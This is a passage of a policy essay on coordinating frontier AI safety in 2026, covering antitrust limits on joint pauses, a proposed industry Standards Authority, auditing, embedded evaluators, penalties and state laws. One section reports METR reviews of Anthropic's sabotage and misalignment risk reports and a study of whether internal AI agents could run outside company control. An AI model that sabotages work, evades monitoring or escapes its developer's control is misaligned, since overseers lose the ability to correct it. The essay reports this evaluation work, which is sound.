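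A formal pausing agreement, in which the companies promise each other to stop, carries the most legal risk. A judge could treat it as a simple limit on output and rule it illegal without considering safety. The damages could be large. If 50 million people pay $20 a month and a three-month pause makes the service worth 10% less to them, they lose $300 million. A court would triple that to $900 million, and each company could be liable for the whole amount.

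The features that would make a pause trustworthy also make it easier to challenge in court. In an assurance game, a company keeps to the pause only if it is confident that its rival will too, so it wants a written promise, inspections and a penalty for cheating. A plaintiff would use all of these to prove that an agreement existed. A vague understanding would be harder to prove illegal, but the company would have little reason to rely on it.

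White House approval would not shield companies from competition law. In 1940 the Supreme Court held that oil companies could not defend a scheme to raise petrol prices by showing that federal officials had known of it and tacitly approved. The September accord is fairly safe because it covers controls and audits and doesn't limit anyone's output. But if the same six companies used their regular meetings to agree on release dates, the president's signature on the accord would not protect them.

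### Would guidance be enough?

In 2024, Anthropic asked the US government for guidance on which kinds of safety coordination are legal. Law firms and think tanks of various political leanings have since supported the idea, including the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026). Supporters say fear of the law prevents both harmless and harmful cooperation. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* quotes Chris Meserole, head of the Frontier Model Forum, on distillation, in which a company trains its model on the outputs of a rival's model. He said members had been cautious even about discussing how to identify it and "have not had a conversation about how to counter it".

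This is good evidence that lawyers restrict what companies discuss, but the companies also have a commercial interest in the example of distillation. Chinese developers have used it to catch up, so stopping it would protect American companies' profits as well as public safety. The companies' fear of competition law is also selective. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models without an exemption, and competition law did not require four companies to weaken their promises to pause unilaterally.

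The Justice Department and the FTC have issued guidance like this before. In April 2014 they stated that antitrust law should not stop companies from sharing information about cyber threats. Companies remained worried because such a statement doesn't bind private plaintiffs or the states, and Congress passed an exemption in December 2015. That law covers traditional cybersecurity but not most AI dangers, and Cybersecurity Dive reported that Congress had extended it only to the end of September 2026.

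A bill introduced in the U.S. Senate on 23 July 2026 would go much further. The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), from the Democrat Adam Schiff and the Republican Jim Banks, would let companies share information about serious AI risks and agree to delay developing or releasing models. They would have to notify the Justice Department before a joint delay but would not need its approval. A company that was sued would have to prove that it had acted in good faith and that no more than an "insubstantial part" of its action served another purpose. The attorney general could ask a court to stop a delay that was likely to increase the overall danger.

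The test of purpose could cause trouble for the leading company, because a joint pause might protect its lead and a plaintiff would argue that commercial advantage was a substantial part of the reason. The bill also has gaps in how it protects rivals. According to a summary from Senator Adam Schiff's office, *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), it doesn't protect price-fixing or boycotts. But in the bill's text, that exclusion applies only to sharing information, so a rival harmed by a joint delay would have to rely on the test of purpose. The bill also sets no maximum length for a delay and keeps the companies' notices secret, so the rival might not know there was anything to challenge.

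Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have particular reason to worry about safety agreements. Suppose the leading companies agree to release a model only if its developer can monitor users and cut off attackers. This rule has a real safety purpose, because nobody can recall a downloaded model, but no open-weight developer would count as safe under it. A judge would find it hard to separate that purpose from the commercial one of excluding competitors, and the companies might not be sure which mattered more to them.

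Critics doubt the companies' motives. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". FTC chair Andrew Ferguson questioned the sincerity of companies that ask for both regulation and an exemption, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. A month earlier, he had described competition between model developers as healthy and pointed to their near-weekly releases (Broadband Breakfast, *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream*, 2026). Ferguson is unlikely to welcome a slowdown, because he measures success by the pace that safety campaigners see as the problem.

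Altman is right that companies needn't wait for an exemption to agree on most safety standards. The antitrust lawyer Evan Miller also argues, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, that existing law allows more coordination than the debate suggests. The Chamber, a business lobby, consulted experts, most of whom opposed a formal exemption but thought official guidance would help. One option is a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it intends to challenge a specific plan. These letters often take months, which is acceptable for agreeing on a common test but too slow for responding to a vulnerability that attackers could exploit the next day.

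### Where the proposals stood by December 2026

Neither guidance nor an exemption seemed close. The Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024. In February 2026 they began an inquiry into new guidelines and invited public comments (DLA Piper, 2026). In March the acting head of the department's antitrust division promised clearer guidance (Eichelberger, 2026), but the Chamber's experts were still asking for it in mid-November.

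In September a senior American official said that enforcers needed to hear more about joint safety work before deciding whether it was a problem (Law360, *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*). By October the administration was calling the companies' request for an exemption "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep competitors out (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Senators had also tried to add a narrow exemption to the annual defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). The House version of the Schiff and Banks bill had not moved past the Judiciary Committee by late August (FastDemocracy, 2026, *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*).

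Congress could avoid the antitrust problem by requiring companies to stop when a model reaches a specified level of danger. Felstead calls this the cleanest solution, because companies that obey a law aren't conspiring, but he also thinks it is the least likely in the near term. The Supreme Court has protected joint lobbying from antitrust suits since 1961, so AI companies can campaign together for such a law, even though agreeing among themselves to slow down would be legally risky.

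## What would make common standards hold?

Congress had passed no such law by December 2026. The nearest thing to a common rulebook was a plan by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to write one themselves, through a Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Much of what outsiders know about this plan comes from people who spoke to reporters anonymously.

### How the plan lost its government overseer

The idea comes from Hassabis's essay *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, published on 14 July, which proposed a body that the industry would mostly pay for and the federal government would oversee. It would set benchmarks, and any model that scored above certain thresholds would count as "Frontier-class". Developers would at first volunteer such models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before deployment in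 the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown. Hassabis wanted it running "before year-end", according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, reported that Sam Altman and Elon Musk called the proposal thoughtful, and that David Sacks preferred it to having the government regulate frontier AI directly. Kahn also cited a Bloomberg report, based on unnamed sources, that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a version under the Securities and Exchange Commission.

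That version stalled in August. A draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*, which relied on two people who had seen the draft. Li, writing for the Chinese financial news service Cailian, adds that AI companies disagreed with one another and the government's priorities had shifted. The three companies then went ahead without the government. They had been talking since before Dario Amodei's September essay, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*.

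| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| The three companies are working on a standards body | OpenAI said so publicly (The Straits Times) |
| They had been in contact for weeks by mid-September | OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, confirmed it (李) |
| It would have no government oversight and start by early 2027 | Unnamed people (The Information) |
| It would set rules for testing and incident reports, and certify auditors | Later press reports of the same story (Stan) |
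| The companies approached Sriram Krishnan about running it | Unnamed people, reported second-hand (李) |

Krishnan was a partner at Andreessen Horowitz and then a White House adviser on AI until June 2026. He might reassure start-ups and the administration, but he would do little to reassure critics who think the body is already too close to the industry.

By early December the companies had not announced a launch, a chief executive or a rulebook. Stan reports that the White House accord's six signatories have to hire auditors by 31 December. Without a common standard, each auditor will measure its client against rules the client wrote.

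### A rule that someone can measure

An auditor can't check a rule as vague as "models must resist misuse." A usable rule for the cyberattack test would specify who runs it, on which version of the model, for how long, and which result prevents a release. For example, it might require an accredited tester to spend six weeks on the final model with its refusals switched off. If the model could break into a defended practice network, the company could not release it until its safeguards blocked 95% of a hidden set of attack requests.

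Even this rule leaves room for argument. If the hidden set contains 200 requests and the safeguards block 190, the true block rate could plausibly be between 91% and 97%. With 2,000 requests, the range narrows to between 94% and 96%. A company that narrowly fails on the smaller set can reasonably argue that it was unlucky, and one that retakes the test often enough will eventually pass by chance. So the standard also has to specify the number of requests and retries.

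Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, argue that there is no settled science of testing frontier models. Benchmarks stop distinguishing models once most score well, and a certificate for one version is weak evidence about the next. They would rather certify a company's testing process and continuous monitoring than a single score. Certifying a process has its own risk. Inspectors in the chemical industry certified plans without asking whether the plans worked, so a process rule also needs at least one test of results.

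Roberts and Ziosi (2025), in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, found considerable ambiguity about what should be standardised, when, and by whom. The sensible response is to start with things people can already count, such as days of testing and hours between an incident and a report. The Authority's reported functions suit that approach, though nobody outside it has seen a draft rule.

### A checker with access

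An auditor usually compares a company's records with a list of rules, while an embedded evaluator works inside the company and forms her own view of the risks, including ones the rules don't cover. She might notice, for example, that the company ran its cyberattack test in full but has been using an untested version of the model internally for a month.

Amodei, Altman, Musk and Hassabis all backed the idea in September. Within a week, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations had signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They asked that no AI company own or govern an evaluator, have other significant business with it, or pay it an amount that depends on what it finds. Under these conditions, evaluators would have full editorial control and would publish their methods, findings and terms of access. Each company would admit several organisations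 with different expertise and let them report where they disagree.

METR, the testing nonprofit, has the longest record of this kind of work. Its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (October 2025) assessed Anthropic's claim that two Claude models posed a "very low but not negligible" risk of sabotage. Anthropic showed METR both the redacted and the unredacted drafts. For a later model, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found the evidence generally clear but called for more analysis in places. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined whether the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally could start running outside their company's control. Four rivals have therefore already let the same outside group study their internal agents. Trade secrets are a smaller obstacle than the comparison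 with nuclear power suggested, as long as the inspector doesn't work for a competitor.

The limits are clearest in METR's most recent review. In August 2026 Anthropic published a 186-page risk report. It covers three dangers, according to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post on the forum LessWrong: misalignment in high-stakes settings, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. In October METR published its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had claimed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July.

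METR's best guess was that this was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. Models become more capable every few months, so this reason for comfort keeps weakening. METR had also seen examples that Anthropic withheld from the published report. These led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, which the report's readers couldn't have discovered.

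METR could not establish that the models were aligned. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that its own methods would have detected a higher risk. Better access alone won't fix this, because the science of detecting misalignment is also immature. A standard can account for this uncertainty by making every favourable review expire when the company has a more capable model, and by requiring the company to publish the reviewer's reasons with the verdict. Otherwise, a company could accurately advertise that "outside experts agree that the risk is low" and still mislead people.

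METR got this access because Anthropic chose to give it. Nguyen and colleagues say that companies usually grant access at their own discretion, under a confidentiality agreement, and for one release at a time. They propose tying several years of funding to several years of access, including access to models the company uses only internally, so that a company can't quietly withdraw the funding or the access.

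Companies also choose their own evaluators, an objection that IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Anthropic Want Outside AI Safety Checks* (2026) raised in September. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asked who audits the AI auditors and called the gap in the accord a "giant loophole". Her firm sells AI audits and would gain from a stricter system, but her question is a good one. Nguyen and colleagues compare companies that fund their own evaluators to the banks that paid for their own credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. The Authority could reduce the problem by assigning evaluators and paying them from a common fund, so that a harsh evaluator wouldn't lose a client.

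### A penalty larger than the gain

Suppose that skipping the six-week test is worth $300 million to a company, and outsiders catch one in four such breaches. The penalty then has to exceed $1.2 billion to deter the company from skipping the test. None of the penalties available in December 2026 was reliably that large.

| Penalty | When it could be large enough | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Expulsion from the Authority | Big customers, insurers or governments deal only with members | No law makes membership a condition of doing business |
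| Publicity | Customers or investors leave | Companies have carried on with failing grades |
| Insurance | A company can't operate without cover | Insurers have few past losses to work from |
| State fines | A court counts many separate violations | About $1 million per violation |
| A ban on selling the model | Almost always, for a major release | It needs a new federal law |

**Expulsion.** FINRA's power to expel a broker works because the law keeps expelled brokers out of the business. The founders have not set out the Authority's enforcement powers, and even if it could expel members, no law would keep an expelled company out of the AI business. The Authority would also start with only three founders and could lose a good part of its budget by expelling one, so the other two would hesitate to do it, and the third would know that. Large customers could make expulsion a stronger threat.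 If banks and government departments bought only from members in good standing, an expelled company would lose far more than six weeks of sales.

**Publicity** is quick and needs no lawyers, but it depends on the Authority publishing what it finds. The nuclear industry's private grades mainly influenced chief executives who had to face one another. That industry also had an insurer and a regulator that could add pressure, which AI companies don't have in the same form.

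**Insurance** turns a distant danger into a yearly cost. Suppose a company buys $10 billion of cover, and its insurer puts the annual chance of a total loss at 1% without the cyberattack test and 0.5% with it. Running the test then cuts the premium needed to cover expected losses from $100 million to $50 million. Saving $50 million a year gives the company a far stronger reason to run the test than a $1 million fine would, but it is still much less than the $300 million gain from skipping the test.

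But the insurer in this example only guessed at 1% and 0.5%, because there is no record of AI catastrophes to calculate them from. A company also can't lose more than it owns, so it has little reason to pay for cover against a disaster that would bankrupt it anyway. Developers are therefore unlikely to set up the shared insurer that Trout proposed unless a law makes them. If the law did require cover, an insurer could make the test a condition of cover, and refusing to cover a developer would work like a ban on sales.

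**State law** provides the only one of these penalties already in force. California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow their published frameworks and to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act applies from 1 January 2027 to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. It sets a 72-hour reporting deadline and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits, which start in 2028 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026).

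The Illinois audits have a serious gap. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* explains that they check whether a company follows its own framework, so a company with a weak framework can pass. The Authority, by contrast, could write a demanding test but has no state power to enforce it.

State law could help enforce the Authority's cyberattack test if members copied the test into their published frameworks. A member that then skipped it would break California law, and from 2028 an Illinois auditor would check for that breach. The fine would be small, but an official finding of a breach would help anyone who later sued the company. A company could avoid these consequences by deleting the test from its framework before skipping it, so the Authority should require members to give several months' public notice before they drop a common rule.

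Congress might remove this backstop. OpenAI's June blueprint for a federal law would copy the three states' rules and then override the states (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026). The companies would gain one set of rules for the whole country, but a state could no longer tighten its law after the next accident. The lawmakers behind the state acts are unlikely to welcome that. They called the summer's incidents "a warning shot to us all" in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026).

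The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft in the House, would improve on Illinois's approach by having federally licensed auditors judge whether a company's precautions are adequate. Transformer interprets the draft as still allowing the company to ignore the auditors' advice.

### Companies that could undercut the rule

Meta and xAI signed the White House accord but are not among the Authority's founders. If they stay out, either could release a model six weeks before a careful rival. Musk called Hassabis's framework a good starting point, which is not a promise to join. The founders could use an approach from the clothing industry and write an agreement that takes effect only when, say, five of the six accord signatories have joined, so that no company would be careful alone. If the agreement needed all six, a single reluctant company could block it.

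Chinese developers of open-weight models are harder to bring into common standards. Kahn reported in July that Moonshot's Kimi K3 almost equalled the best American models. In October the company released Kimi K3.1 Pro after removing material about cyberattacks from its training data. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), the removal reduced the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, compared with 33% for its predecessor.

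Moonshot accepted a weaker product to reduce misuse, although no American agreement bound it, so a safety practice can spread to a company that hasn't signed one. But Moonshot gave up 9.5 points of a 57.5-point gain, and the model still became far better at hacking. Moonshot also published the weights in November, so a skilled user can train a downloaded copy on the missing material, and Moonshot can't take the model back.

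Whether an American standard can hold without Chinese companies depends on what it requires. In December 2026 the best Chinese open-weight models were still some months behind the leading American ones. A six-week test would shorten that lead without ending it, but a year's pause would probably end it. A testing standard can therefore hold without Chinese companies, at least while the gap lasts, but a long joint slowdown probably can't.

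The United States could make the standard a condition of selling there, and Kahn notes that this would bind foreign companies that want American users. It would not apply to a model that a government built for its own army. *US still pinning down AI approach* (Hess, 2026) reports that the White House was also considering a ban on Chinese open models in August, over the objections of Nvidia and other technology companies. Such a ban would stop an American bank from using Kimi, but it would not stop a criminal from downloading Kimi to attack the bank. The ban would mostly protect American developers from a cheaper rival. This protection might make them more willing to accept costly safety rules, but it would also give them a commercial reason to exaggerate the danger of Chinese models.

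### Who can change the rule?

A cyberattack test written in January may be useless by summer. Hassabis suggested updating the tests about every three months. The companies would help write them at first. Later, the body would write its own and keep them hidden so that developers couldn't train their models to pass. But competition law favours open drafting and a right of appeal, which take time. The Authority may need to send urgent warnings to members within days and change binding tests every quarter.

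Companies may also use revisions to loosen the rules, as several did with their own safety frameworks. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes a federal regulator whose standards could never fall below a level already set. The regulator could also take emergency action against threats the standards didn't cover, subject to quick review by a judge. A rule that can only tighten will sometimes preserve a bad test. The Authority could avoid that by letting members replace a test once independent evaluators agree that the new one protects people at least as well.

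The people who vote on these changes matter more than the timetable. Hassabis wanted independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers on the board, but it isn't known whether the Authority would keep those seats. Nguyen and colleagues would add public-interest groups and allied governments, partly because officials in Brussels or Tokyo will be reluctant to accept standards from a body that American companies pay for. They warn that adding seats isn't enough. Public members outnumber industry members on FINRA's board, yet people still worry that the public members' conflicts of interest can pull the board away from the public's priorities. They therefore want neutral sources to fund the writing of standards and companies to fund shared testing equipment. Neutral funding is affordable because drafting a rule costs far less than the computing power needed to test a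 large model.

The public's priorities differ from the companies'. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) cites polling in which 57% of Americans favoured immediate federal regulation and 63% favoured a pause in AI development and data centre construction until safeguards were in place. None of the Authority's reported functions concerns the speed of AI development.

Secrecy would make it harder for outsiders to take part. In September a coalition of advocates asked President Trump to publish the voluntary framework under which the government reviews frontier models (ARI (2026)). While the framework stays confidential, outsiders can't tell whether the Authority's tests are stricter or weaker than the government's. Some results should stay secret, such as a working method for attacking a power grid. Nguyen and colleagues suggest agreeing in advance to make ratings public, give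 the company confidential findings and reserve classified details for cleared officials.

### Jobs for safety staff

The Authority would need people who understand frontier models, and most of them work for the companies it is supposed to check. Safety staff at those companies could take on three jobs that wouldn't require outsiders to simply trust the companies.

| Job | Why safety staff suit it | Independence they would need |
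|---|---|---|
| Writing tests | They know how models fail and how developers game a benchmark | No access to the hidden questions, and no vote on their own employer's results |
| Reporting incidents | They often learn of an escape or a break-in first | A direct line to the Authority and protection from dismissal |
| Serving as the named responsible officer | They can judge whether a test was real or a formality | Power to refuse to sign, pay unconnected to launch dates, and removal only by the board |

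Writing tests requires the least independence, because others can inspect the tests. A tester from OpenAI may favour tests that OpenAI's models pass, but staff from Google and Anthropic have good reason to object. The greater danger is that all three companies would avoid a test that all their models fail. Only an outside member of the drafting group would have a reason to propose such a test.

SB 53 protects safety staff who take certain warnings to officials or colleagues. It might not protect a tester who called a private Authority before telling her managers, because the Authority is neither. OpenAI's dismissal of METR's technical contact will have made staff at every company think about the risk of reporting. The founders could address this in their contract by promising not to punish anyone who reports to the Authority in good faith and letting an outside arbitrator decide disputes.

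The named officer needs the most independence because she can delay a launch. Under Anthropic's policy, the Responsible Scaling Officer already shares launch decisions with the chief executive. The Authority could require every member to have such an officer and to tell the Authority promptly if she leaves or refuses to sign. A chief executive could still replace her with someone more agreeable, but the Authority would know she had left.

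### Should AI companies regulate themselves?

Supporters of self-regulation have a good practical case. The companies have the experts, the computing power and the money, and they can change a test faster than Congress can amend a law. The Trump administration also doesn't want a licensing system. Kahn thought a body like FINRA might not be the best model but could be "the closest thing we are going to get" under Trump.

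Bill Gates said in September that self-regulation is not enough for AI, and Nick Clegg, a former Meta executive, also criticised the idea that week, according to Stan. Nader Henein of the research firm Gartner told the magazine CIO that self-regulation necessarily creates conflicts of interest. Critics can also point to FINRA's record. Its former head of enforcement, Brad Bennett, said its fines were so low that some large brokerages found it cheaper to pay them than to comply. A consulting firm found that in the first year after FINRA gained the power to label high-risk firms "restricted", it labelled none, although at least 13 seemed to qualify. That firm advises people who sue brokers, so it has an interest in finding FINRA lax. Unlike FINRA, the planned Authority would have no federal agency above it and no law that puts expelled firms out of business.

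The reply is that government regulators also have conflicts of interest, and that outside evaluators, published results and public board members can limit the industry's conflicts. The strength of this reply depends on which safeguards the founders adopt, and they have announced none.

Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He said the dispute was over who writes the rules and whose interests they protect. His company competes with theirs, but regulatory capture is a real risk here. Fixed requirements such as a six-week test burden a small developer much more than a large one. Hassabis would exempt every model below the frontier thresholds, which would spare most start-ups. But the body sets those thresholds, and if the founders controlled it, they could lower one just as a small rival was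 becoming a serious competitor. Independent members should therefore set the thresholds, and a company that has just crossed one should get help with the cost of its first test.

Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) contrasts Hassabis's plan with Amodei's proposal for a federal agency, modelled on the one that regulates aviation, that could block model releases from the day it opened. Such an agency would solve the problem of penalties and much of the problem of domestic coverage. It could also be captured by the companies it regulated, and a hostile president could use it against a company he disliked. Congress hasn't created one, so for now the alternative to the Authority is a mix of company policies, state laws and the accord. The Authority would probably be an improvement on those, provided legislators didn't conclude from it that the problem was solved. The chemical industry's code reassured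 investors in a similar way before it had done much about pollution.

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, accepted the practical argument for starting with a voluntary scheme but wanted "a clear and precise roadmap" to a mandatory one. Hassabis's original plan at least outlined such a roadmap, because federal law would eventually have kept untested models off the American market. The founders can't make their own rules compulsory, but they could set a date by which they will ask Congress to do so and publish the test results that legislators would need.
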